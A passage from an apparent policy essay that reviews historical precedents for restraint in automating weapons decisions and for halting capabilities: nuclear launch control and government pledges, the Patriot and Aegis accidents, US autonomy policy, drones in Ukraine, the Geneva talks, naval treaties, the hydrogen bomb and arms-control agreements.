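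One success is also very little data. Even if people had correctly judged ten independent alarms like this one, their error rate could still be high: with a 26% chance of error per alarm, they would get all ten right about one time in twenty. People also cause false alarms. In November 1979, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had fed a training exercise into the live system.

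Petrov's false alarm, caused by sunlight reflecting off clouds, is evidence against launching automatically on warning. It is weaker evidence against Perimeter, which in Yarynich's account waited for explosions on the ground and would not have reacted to the clouds.

### What governments have promised

Governments only recently began to state publicly that they limit what machines may decide about nuclear launch. The Arms Control Association has collected these statements, and their wording varies more than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests.

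| Statement | Key words | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons | Working paper for a treaty conference; not binding |
| United States and China, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Affirmation by two leaders; not binding |
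| US defence law for fiscal year 2025, section 1638 | AI should not weaken the principle that a president's order needs "positive human actions" to carry it out | Statute, in the form of a statement of policy |
| United States, May 2026 | A human "in the loop" in "all cases", both to inform the president's decisions and to carry them out | National report to a treaty conference; not binding |

The 2022 paper is the broadest of the first three because it covers the information given to a leader as well as the order the leader issues. The US-China sentence covers only the decision. If an AI system assessed the warning, ranked the options and recommended one, and a president then chose it, that would satisfy the US-China sentence. Under the 2022 paper, one could at least question whether people had been involved enough in "informing" the choice. The American statute covers how people carry out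 the president's order. It is the only one of the four that is law, but it declares a policy without attaching a penalty, and Congress can change it. A Senate committee addressed nuclear launch again in its own text in 2026.

The other statements are looser still. Russia told the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that human judgement plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons". China's white paper of November 2025 puts "all relevant weapons systems" under human control, and India promised in February 2026 to keep decisions about nuclear weapons under human control. Pakistan supports "meaningful human control" and urges every nuclear-armed state to endorse it. The Arms Control Association lists no statement from Israel or North Korea.

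Most of this wording would permit predelegation, since a general is also a human decision-maker. Much of it might also permit Perimeter, as long as the crew was in the bunker. Because there are no agreed definitions, as SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025) also notes, a government could automate much of its command system and truthfully say it had kept its word.

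This helps explain why governments have disavowed AI launch so easily without formally renouncing it, as Perry World House observed in November 2026. Each government can decide what its disavowal covers. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who had argued for a US-Chinese statement before there was one, call it a valuable first step and say much work remains.

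### Who voted against a common rule

Mexico proposed a resolution on AI in nuclear command, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, and the United Nations General Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of the systems that command nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines stating that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to voluntarily tell other states how they put this into practice. Despite the verb "demands", the resolution is a non-binding recommendation.

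The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents: Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of them have nuclear weapons. According to RSIS's *Global governance of the AI-nuclear nexus*, every nuclear-weapon state either abstained or voted against, so China, which is not among the nine, abstained.

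So the three governments that wrote the 2022 paper all rejected a text whose main demand resembles their own promise. But the resolution goes further by covering whole command and communications systems, where the 2022 paper covers critical actions, and by calling for published doctrine. Either difference could explain the votes. General hostility to rules on military AI can't explain all of them, because Britain and France did not oppose a broader resolution on that subject the same day.

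The United States opposed both resolutions, though it had supported a similar version of the broader one in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes its reason for changing sides, which was that the text might lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". That reason was given for the broader text but would also fit the nuclear one. Washington reaffirmed its own nuclear policy five months after the vote, which suggests that it objected to others writing the rule rather than to keeping a person in charge.

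The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026. Pressure also came that year from the 75 countries that have joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, whose review conference called on 4 December for all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those states boycotted the conference, according to an Associated Press story carried by 95.5 WSB, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

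### What the restraint cost

The nuclear launch precedent does well on the tests of ability and duration. Soviet engineers could have connected Perimeter's sensors directly to its command rockets, and if Yarynich is right, they considered doing so but kept the human crew. The limit seems to have lasted through the end of the Soviet Union and several generations of computers, even as governments let New START expire and kept improving their nuclear weapons.

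Outsiders cannot easily observe whether states keep this limit. Americans could not read Eisenhower's instructions for about four decades, and Perimeter became widely known in the West only in 1993, when Blair wrote about it. In both cases outsiders had believed that leaders kept tighter control than they did. *Artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons* (2025) accepts that agreements to restrict AI would be hard to verify and recommends that states limit themselves. The Arms Control Association wants a formal commitment, preferably binding, with regular reports from military officials, independent audits, and automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading towards nuclear escalation.

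The record is much weaker on payoff than its length suggests, because neither country had much to gain from automating the decision. Removing the crew from Perimeter would have saved a few minutes in a response that came only after nuclear explosions, and it would have exposed the Soviet Union to the faults of its own sensors. The United States could rely on a general positioned to survive an attack, and from 1961 to 1990 it kept one in the air around the clock aboard a command post called Looking Glass. This was expensive, so in a sense the precedent passes the test of cost. But the Air Force would have wanted the aircraft even if no one had proposed a machine instead, because it protected American command against a surprise attack.

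The limits on people did interfere with readiness, and they have held less consistently. Civilian custody lasted only until it threatened to slow the bombers down. The president's monopoly gave way to predelegation, and if Blair is right, the Minuteman codes became a formality. Kennedy's locks are the best example in this history of restraint despite a military disadvantage, because commanders accepted some risk of delay and the locks stayed. But a president was imposing that limit on subordinates, which is easier than a government restraining itself. The limit on machines has not faced the same pressure, because whenever a government needed a faster or more durable decision, it could give the authority to another person.

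A few people have argued that this is no longer enough. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an automated American response system in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, arguing that new weapons leave a president too little time. If they are right about the time, keeping a person in the decision will begin to have drawbacks. So far there is little sign that the Pentagon wants such a system. Scharre and Depp report that AI for nuclear operations has lower priority there than AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

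The temptation is stronger in the work that comes before a launch decision. Agahi describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to weed out false missile tracks by speed, shape and altitude, and a Pentagon effort to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts would miss. These tools could well prevent the next false alarm, but they also change the information that the person making the decision relies on. Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who led the Pentagon's first AI centre, thinks the most consequential risks may come from AI that shapes what commanders believe, more than from AI with authority over the weapons (*Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, 2026). The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* adds that if AI speeds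 up a crisis enough, people will have to rely on AI to keep up with it. Petrov could doubt the satellites partly because the radar was a separate source. An officer whose software had already merged the two into a single assessment would find it harder to doubt either one.

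## Conventional weapons: from sea mines to armed drones

Militaries have much more reason to resist limits on autonomy in conventional weapons than in nuclear ones. A government gives up little by keeping a person in a nuclear launch decision, but sailors who stop to approve each shot at an incoming missile may lose their ship. The pressure to allow autonomy in conventional weapons also began earlier, since navies were laying mines that exploded without an order decades before the first atomic bomb.

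### Mines and the one-hour rule

A contact mine explodes when a hull touches it, whoever owns the ship. During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid mines off northern China, and many broke loose. A Chinese delegate told the Hague peace conference of 1907 that drifting mines had killed five or six hundred Chinese civilians.

The conference responded with a convention on automatic contact mines. It required unanchored mines to become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them lost control of them, anchored mines to become harmless as soon as they broke free, and torpedoes to become harmless as soon as they missed. The convention did not require a person to approve each explosion, so it was weaker than most of the autonomy caps now proposed for AI, but it did limit how long some weapons could operate after a person released them.

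The delegates set looser rules for anchored mines, the kind navies most wanted. An anchored mine could stay live as long as its cable held, although governments promised to do their utmost to limit the time. Britain had proposed a total ban on unanchored mines and tighter limits on anchored ones, but Germany, which had a smaller fleet and more use for mines, resisted. The convention also forbade mining an enemy's coast with the "sole object" of intercepting merchant ships. A navy could always evade this rule by claiming another object, yet France and Germany still refused to accept it.

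The convention did not legally bind the belligerents in 1914, because it applied only if all of them had joined and Russia had not. A German ship mined the sea off Suffolk within a day of Britain's entry into the war. In 1918 Britain and the United States laid about 70,000 anchored mines between Orkney and Norway. The American mines carried switches meant to disarm them if they floated to the surface, roughly as the convention required. In 1939 Germany began using magnetic mines, which explode without contact and so arguably fell outside the convention's wording.

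The convention is still in force, and the International Court of Justice drew on it in 1986 in ruling that the United States should have warned shipping about mines in Nicaraguan waters. But the convention is a weak precedent for restraint. A drifting mine can easily sink its owner's ships, so a navy gives up little by designing it to become harmless. Anchored mines could close a port or a strait, and navies laid hundreds of thousands of them.

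### Handing over the last seconds

In 1943 Germany and the United States both introduced torpedoes that steered themselves towards the sound of propellers. The German version could home on the submarine that fired it, so it stayed unarmed for its first 400 metres, and crews had orders to dive and keep quiet after firing. In later weapons, more of the decision about what to attack was automated.

| Weapon | What people decide | What the machine decides |
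|---|---|---|
| Anchored mine | Where to lay it | When to explode, and so which ship to sink |
| Homing torpedo | Which ship or convoy to fire at | Which propeller to follow |
| Ship's gun in automatic mode | When to switch automatic mode on | Which incoming object to shoot, and when |
| Radar-hunting drone | Which area to search and which kinds of radar to attack | Which radar to hit |

Navies automated their ships' defences because crews have so little time to react to a missile. One that skims the waves at 300 metres a second may come over the horizon about 27 kilometres away, which gives the crew 90 seconds. One that flies twice as fast gives them 45. The American Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can search, track and fire by itself. On ships with the more elaborate Aegis system, the crew can set rules in advance for which targets the system may engage alone, based on their speed,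 height and direction. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes crews who leave the most automatic rules off until they expect an attack, and who can block every launch with a switch.

Accidents at sea supported both sides of the argument over autonomy. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, while the ship's Phalanx gun was on standby. In July 1988 the crew of the Aegis cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computers had correctly shown the airliner climbing, but some of the crew believed it was diving towards them. In 1991 the frigate Jarrett's Phalanx, in an automatic mode, fired at a cloud of radar decoys and hit the battleship Missouri, though nobody was hurt.

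Loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to attack, extended automatic targeting from defence to offence. One of them, the Israeli Harpy, dives on enemy radars without anyone approving the particular target. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) dates the Harpy to the late 1980s and argues that earlier rules already cover weapons like it, because it tracks a simple signal and behaves predictably.

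Some armed forces moved the other way. In the 1980s the US Navy had a version of the Tomahawk missile that could fly hundreds of kilometres and then search for a ship. By Scharre's account, officers were reluctant to fire it because they could not be sure which ship it would find, and the navy withdrew it in the 1990s without using it in combat. The Harpy's maker later built the Harop, which sends video to an operator who can choose the target and call off the attack. In both cases, users had practical reasons to want a person involved, since hitting the wrong ship would at least waste the missile.

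### The Patriot losses of 2003

The Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode its crew approves each launch, and in automatic mode it can fire without their approval. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both airmen.

The British inquiry found that the battery's computer had classified the Tornado as a missile homing on the battery's radar. The criteria for that class of missile were too broad, and the aircraft's identification signal had probably failed. The crew was in the loop, but its control was close to nominal because it had about a minute to decide, little contact with headquarters, and training that had taught it to fire early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have changed its classification.

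The next day an American F-16 pilot, warned that a radar had locked on to the aircraft, fired at the radar, which belonged to another Patriot battery, and damaged it. Commanders then tried to prevent further accidents by keeping launchers on standby, so that a system in automatic mode could not fire. On 2 April, Scharre writes, a battery's screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. The system was still in automatic mode and fired at once, killing Nathan White, a US Navy pilot.

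The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. It counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and 60 Patriot batteries, compared with nine engagements with enemy ballistic missiles. If every sortie had come within view of every battery, there would have been about 2.5 million chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even an error rate of one in a million would have produced two or three mistakes. The real number of encounters was smaller, but the calculation shows why a system designed for heavy missile attacks was dangerous among so many friendly aircraft.

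The board wanted operators to have more control, along with better displays and training. Three accidents in eleven days had given the army strong reasons to strengthen human control, and it revised the software and its procedures. But it kept the automatic mode, which can fire without human control, because some missile attacks leave no time for anything else. John Hawley, an army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot for decades, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that crews needed much deeper training to supervise the automatic mode properly.

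### What the Pentagon requires

The United States adopted a general policy on autonomous weapons in November 2012, with Directive 3000.09, and revised it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

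That phrase requires less than it may seem to. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites an explanation by Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service that the directive requires people to be involved in deciding "how, when, where, and why the weapon will be employed", but not to control it manually. An officer might assess an area, decide to send the weapon there, and let it choose its own targets. American officials have also told other governments that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the circumstances, so the phrase sets no fixed minimum.

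The directive does contain a more precise limit, similar to the one-hour rule of 1907. A weapon must complete its attacks within a period and an area consistent with its commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or request further instructions.

Autonomous weapons that are not exempt need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before use in the field. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

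This review does not cover semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. It also exempts supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, as long as they target equipment and not people. That exemption covers much of the automatic air defence already in service, and the 2023 revision extended it to the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. For other weapons, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The review is therefore weakest in situations where delay would do the most harm.

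Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the 2023 revision, said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The text grew from 15 pages to 24, with ethical principles and a flow chart for officials. Experts quoted in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) still read it as encouragement. The Arms Control Association also thought the clearer review process would make it easier to get robotic weapons approved.

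Outsiders have struggled to learn how the reviews work in practice. DefenseScoop (2023) questioned the Pentagon for months and learned little. Congress has since used three successive annual defence acts to get more information for itself. They require the Pentagon to explain any change to the directive within 30 days, report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and give notice of each waiver within 30 days. Basumallik and colleagues still see a gap, because the Pentagon need not tell Congress when a waiver lasts longer than expected.

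### The Senate's attempt to make it law

A defence secretary can rewrite a directive without a vote in Congress. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". On 5 June President Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told the Pentagon to review it every year after that. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth, worried that a hurried revision might shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement. By then the directive had also come up in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over contract terms.

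On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would write the existing policy review into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also make "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control if it failed. The weapon would have to keep records of how it selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses.

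The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. It assigns part of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon had asked to cut by two-thirds. It does not mention the waiver, and Basumallik and colleagues think it is unclear whether the waiver could remain in effect under the new standards.

The committee wrote a flat prohibition on using AI for a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". This would go further than the 2025 defence act, which only declared a policy, although the committee did not adopt a separate proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting. The contrast within one bill fits the argument from payoff fairly well. Senators were ready to forbid automation where the Pentagon had shown little interest in it, but they asked for supervision, records and tests where the Pentagon wanted it badly.

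None of this had become law by early December. Senate Democrats blocked the bill in July because of the war with Iran, and the House passed a different version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The House text is much less detailed, but it would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and require it to identify the people responsible for each use of force. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step towards attaching the defence bill to a stopgap spending measure (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). Negotiators could still change or drop the section on autonomous weapons.

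### Drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, radio jamming has probably done more than the need for speed to push drones towards autonomy. A pilot usually steers a small attack drone by watching its video. Jammers can cut the link as the drone nears its target, and hills or buildings may block the signal when it flies low, so many drones lose contact just before they hit.

The common remedy is to automate the last part of the flight. The pilot finds a vehicle and marks it on the screen, and software then tracks the image and steers the drone for the last few hundred metres, with or without a signal. Kateryna Bondar, in a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), estimated that this raises the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. An army would then need one or two drones per target instead of five to ten. Under the Pentagon's definitions, such a drone is a semi-autonomous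 weapon because a person selected the target, and it would not need senior review.

There is also evidence that some drones choose their own targets, though much of it comes from manufacturers and opposing militaries. The Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* in 2023 that its Scout drone could recognise 64 types of Russian military equipment and had attacked without human control on a small scale. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that searches for and selects its own targets. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Russia's Lancet, a loitering munition widely used in Ukraine, as reportedly able to target autonomously, and note that a loitering munition may switch between modes during a mission. Video of the explosion doesn't show whether a pilot or a program chose the target, and the wreckage may not show it either.

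Since 2024 both armies have also kept pilots in control by using large numbers of drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries the video and cannot be jammed by radio. The spool adds weight and the cable limits the range, but the pilot can search a wood for a hidden gun until the moment of impact. No rule required this. The armies kept pilots because people were still better than cheap software at finding targets and telling them from decoys.

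The Pentagon wants to adopt cheap drones on a similar scale. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the American armed forces' scattered drone programmes. Each service will set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). A Senate committee had already proposed a robot warfare command under a four-star general (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*).

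The command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Creating it requires legislation, but the memo setting the timetable says Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Its mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive weapons with cheap ones. Despite its name, the command will cover all kinds of uncrewed systems, including many that people fly by remote control, so creating it does not by itself loosen any limit on what machines may decide. But having one pilot for each drone becomes expensive when an army wants to use thousands at once, so the command will have a reason to use fewer pilots.

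### Thirteen years of talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2013–14 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that regulates particular arms. The talks require consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. In 2023 the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a binding treaty by 2026.

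On 21 November 2026 governments agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons and gave experts two years to draw up a text, but left open whether it would be legally binding, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States and Russia, which are both building weapons that the text would cover, have resisted binding rules. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement.

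The experts will have to settle what an autonomous weapon is. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report criticism that the American definition is broad enough to include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. Other proposed definitions, including one that requires the weapon to expand its own abilities beyond what people expect, are so narrow that they exclude almost everything in service. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the term should include software that combines sensor data and selects targets, even if a separate drone or missile delivers the attack. A rule that covered only the drone would not apply to this software.

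The Red Cross has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can predict well enough. For other autonomous weapons, it would restrict the types of target, the duration and area of use, and the situations in which armies could use them, and it would require human supervisors who are able to intervene. Most governments would find the restrictions on duration and area easier to accept than a rule requiring approval for every shot. Many of their weapons already have such limits, for the same reason that navies don't want their own mines to drift.

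### Did the caps give way?

One could read this history as evidence that militaries keep human approval only until it puts them at a disadvantage. Navies accepted automatic fire when missiles became too fast for them, the US Army kept it after it had killed friendly pilots, and armies in Ukraine automated the end of a drone's flight when jammers made pilots less useful. The US directive exempts the systems that most need speed and allows a waiver for urgent cases.

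Defenders of the directive can reply that people have kept the decisions that matter most. A crew decides when to turn on automatic defence and what it may shoot at. Most Ukrainian pilots still choose the vehicle their drone will hit. The machine attacks within limits that a person set, and a commander is responsible for the result.

This reply is accurate about most weapons now in use, but it defines human control very broadly. The captain who laid an anchored mine in 1914 also chose the place, the time and the kind of target. If that counts as control, so does the use of almost any deliberately deployed weapon, and the survival of such control is weak evidence of restraint. A firmer precedent would be a rule that kept a person approving individual attacks when removing that person would have won battles. Nothing from the mines of 1907 to the drones in Ukraine clearly meets that standard.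 The withdrawn Tomahawk comes fairly close, because the navy gave up a very long-range weapon, but its officers doubted that the missile would hit the right ship.

The surrender reading also has a weakness, because speed alone does not explain which weapons were automated. Firing faster helps on land as well as at sea, yet for several decades after ships automated their defence against missiles, armies mostly did not automate attacks on ground vehicles. A small object flying at a ship at twice the speed of sound is almost certainly a missile, but a truck on a road might be carrying soldiers or vegetables, and until recently no program could tell a tank from a bus reliably enough for an army to trust it with the choice. Law and professional habit played some part in the delay, but armies had no machine good enough to make automation attractive. The long survival of human targeting on land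 therefore does badly on the test of ability, and better recognition software will remove much of the technical barrier that has protected it.

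## Attempts to halt the growth of a capability

Armies left people to choose targets on land partly because no machine could do it well. In some halts on capability, governments more clearly gave up something they were able to do, because they stopped building weapons that their shipyards or laboratories had already started.

### Battleships

The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a naval conference in Washington in November 1921, while the American and Japanese navies were in the middle of large building programmes. He proposed to stop building battleships, scrap a list of named ships and fix the relative size of the fleets. Five powers signed a treaty along these lines in February 1922. It paused the construction of battleships and battlecruisers for ten years, with a few exceptions, and limited later ones to 35,000 tons each. The United States and the British Empire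 could each keep a total of 525,000 tons of these ships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The United States had to scrap 30 existing or planned ships, Britain 23 and Japan 17.

In 1930 the same powers met in London and extended the pause to the end of 1936. Their new agreement, the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, let France and Italy build a few replacements they were already entitled to build. The three largest navies also accepted limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

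The United States probably gave up the most. Its 1919 plan would have added more than 50 first-line ships and overtaken the Royal Navy, according to *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022). But American voters were in a recession and did not want to pay for them. Japan's admirals wanted a limit of 70% of American tonnage and got 60%. In return, Britain and the United States promised not to fortify new bases in much of the Pacific. The Japanese prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, needed the emperor's help to get the 1930 treaty past the naval staff and again to win the Privy Council's approval, according to a history published by the U.S. Naval Institute. Six weeks after that approval, a gunman shot Hamaguchi, who died the following year.

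The halt on battleships lasted 14 years, mostly while it was saving money for the countries that signed, and the treaties ended once governments no longer expected to gain from them. Japan gave notice in 1934, demanded a fleet as large as the American and British ones, and walked out of the last talks in January 1936. According to the U.S. Naval Institute history, political leaders in the 1920s believed that cutting arms spending would bring prosperity, but by the mid-1930s they believed that government spending would, even if it went on warships.

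Naval power kept growing in the meantime. The treaty left navies almost no room for new battleships but plenty for aircraft carriers, so the United States and Japan finished several half-built battlecruisers and battleships as carriers. The ban on new Pacific bases also pushed American admirals to develop submarines and carriers with a longer range. Carriers mattered more than battleships in the Pacific war, and the experimentation forced on the Americans helped them fight it better.

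### The hydrogen bomb

In 1949 some of the scientists who had built the atomic bomb tried to stop the development of the hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super", before anyone knew how to make one. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb that August, and the US Atomic Energy Commission was considering the Super, which could destroy 100 square miles or more, according to a memorandum in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. The commission asked its scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, for their opinion.

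The General Advisory Committee (1949) advised against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Six of the eight members present wanted the United States to renounce the weapon whatever other countries did. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in pledging not to build the weapon. They thought the pledge would not need inspectors, because a country would have to test the weapon and other countries could detect the test. If a country broke the pledge, the United States could retaliate with the atomic bombs it already had.

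President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead on 31 January 1950, citing his duty as commander-in-chief to ensure the country could defend itself. The United States exploded a thermonuclear device in November 1952. Nine months later, the Soviet Union tested a weapon that relied partly on fusion, and in 1955 it tested a full hydrogen bomb.

In Scientific American's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, judged the committee's advice "basically correct". York argued that the United States could have waited safely, because it had large atomic bombs and would have caught up soon after any Soviet test. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin's government would have continued its work regardless and seen American restraint as a trick or as stupidity. Sakharov's account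 is strong evidence against relying on a mutual pledge, but York's argument doesn't depend on Soviet restraint.

The hydrogen bomb is a discouraging precedent for halts. Truman would not forgo the weapon while a rival might build it, even though two conditions favored a halt. The United States had no working weapon to give up, since nobody found a workable design until 1951, and other governments could have detected a violation without inspectors.

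### Nuclear agreements

Governments did later agree to limit nuclear weapons, and some of these limits lasted for decades.

| Agreement | What it limited | Who accepted it | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958 | All nuclear tests | United States, Soviet Union, Britain | Nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Tests in the air, under water and in space | The same three at first; France and China stayed out | Still in force |
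| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | New nuclear-armed states | Nearly every state, but never India, Israel or Pakistan | Still in force; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles | United States, Soviet Union | 30 years, until the United States withdrew |
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Number of missile launchers | United States, Soviet Union | Five years formally, about nine more in practice |
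| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | All nuclear explosions | 179 states have ratified it, but not all those whose ratification it needs | Not yet in force |
| New START, 2010 | Deployed strategic warheads (1,550 each) and their missiles and bombers | United States, Russia | 15 years, until it expired |

The 1963 ban on nuclear tests did little to slow weapons development. The nuclear powers moved their tests underground and went on designing new warheads, as IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) points out. The testing moratorium the largest powers have kept since the 1990s comes closer to a halt. The United States last tested in 1992 and France and China in 1996, and since 1998 only North Korea has openly exploded a nuclear weapon. Earthquake sensors can detect all but very small underground explosions, so others can observe whether states comply.

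The United States has given up little by not testing. It had carried out more than 1,000 tests before it stopped, and its laboratories use the data in computer simulations to maintain and modify warheads. Experts interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) expected other countries to follow if it resumed full tests, which would give them a chance to catch up. China has had more to gain from testing, because it stopped after only 45 tests and has since begun rapidly expanding its arsenal. If China has kept to the moratorium, this is one of the better examples in the nuclear record of a country holding back despite a strong reason to test.

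That condition is now in political dispute. Donald Trump accused Russia and China of secret tests in late 2025, which both deny, and the American and Russian governments threatened to resume testing (Lederer (2026), *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). Trump told the Pentagon to start testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, but the Department of Energy is responsible for testing nuclear weapons, and later statements from the administration did not settle whether he meant explosions (Lewis and Stein (2025), *A Return to Nuclear Testing*). By September 2026, the Russian newspaper Kommersant was describing the moratorium itself as in doubt (*Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026)).

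The ABM Treaty restricted development more directly than the others. It allowed a few fixed defensive sites but forbade both sides to develop or test missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. These limits were easy to accept for the first decade, because each side could overwhelm any defence the other built for less than it cost to build. The United States shut down its only permitted site in 1976, months after it became fully operational. The limits became harder to accept in 1983, when Ronald Reagan proposed a shield that would include weapons in space. Congress refused to fund tests that would violate the traditional reading of the treaty, and the treaty survived. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union had built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, which it admitted in 1989 was a violation. George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty in 2002 to build defences against small attacks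 from states such as North Korea. Since January 2025, American policy has again been to build interceptors in space.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the most successful agreement in the table, but it limits the spread of a capability, not its growth. John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) counts only ten that have ever acquired them, including South Africa, which dismantled its arsenal. Several states that held back could have gone further. Sweden gave up a serious programme. South Korea and Taiwan stopped theirs under American pressure, so those two cases are better evidence for enforcement than for voluntary restraint. The treaty also obliges the five recognised nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament, but it never stopped them from designing better weapons. An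 equivalent rule for AI would keep most countries from training advanced models but let the leading countries continue.

Strategic arms treaties capped numbers, and both sides found ways around the caps. SALT I froze missile launchers just as engineers were learning to put several warheads on one missile, so the number of warheads still rose steeply. New START limited warheads but allowed each side to replace old missiles with better ones. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, which ended the exchange of data, although it said it would respect the limits.

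When New START expired in February 2026, there was reportedly a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months (Lewis and Stein (2026), *(Just Like) New START is Over*). Russia had offered to keep the treaty's main limits, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China (Kommersant (2026), *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*). China resists joining because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two countries (Outlook India (2026), *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms*). In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp (2026), *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). The three presidents met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova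 (2026), *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). Each of them can interpret that principle alone, as with the pledges on human control.

### Pauses in biology

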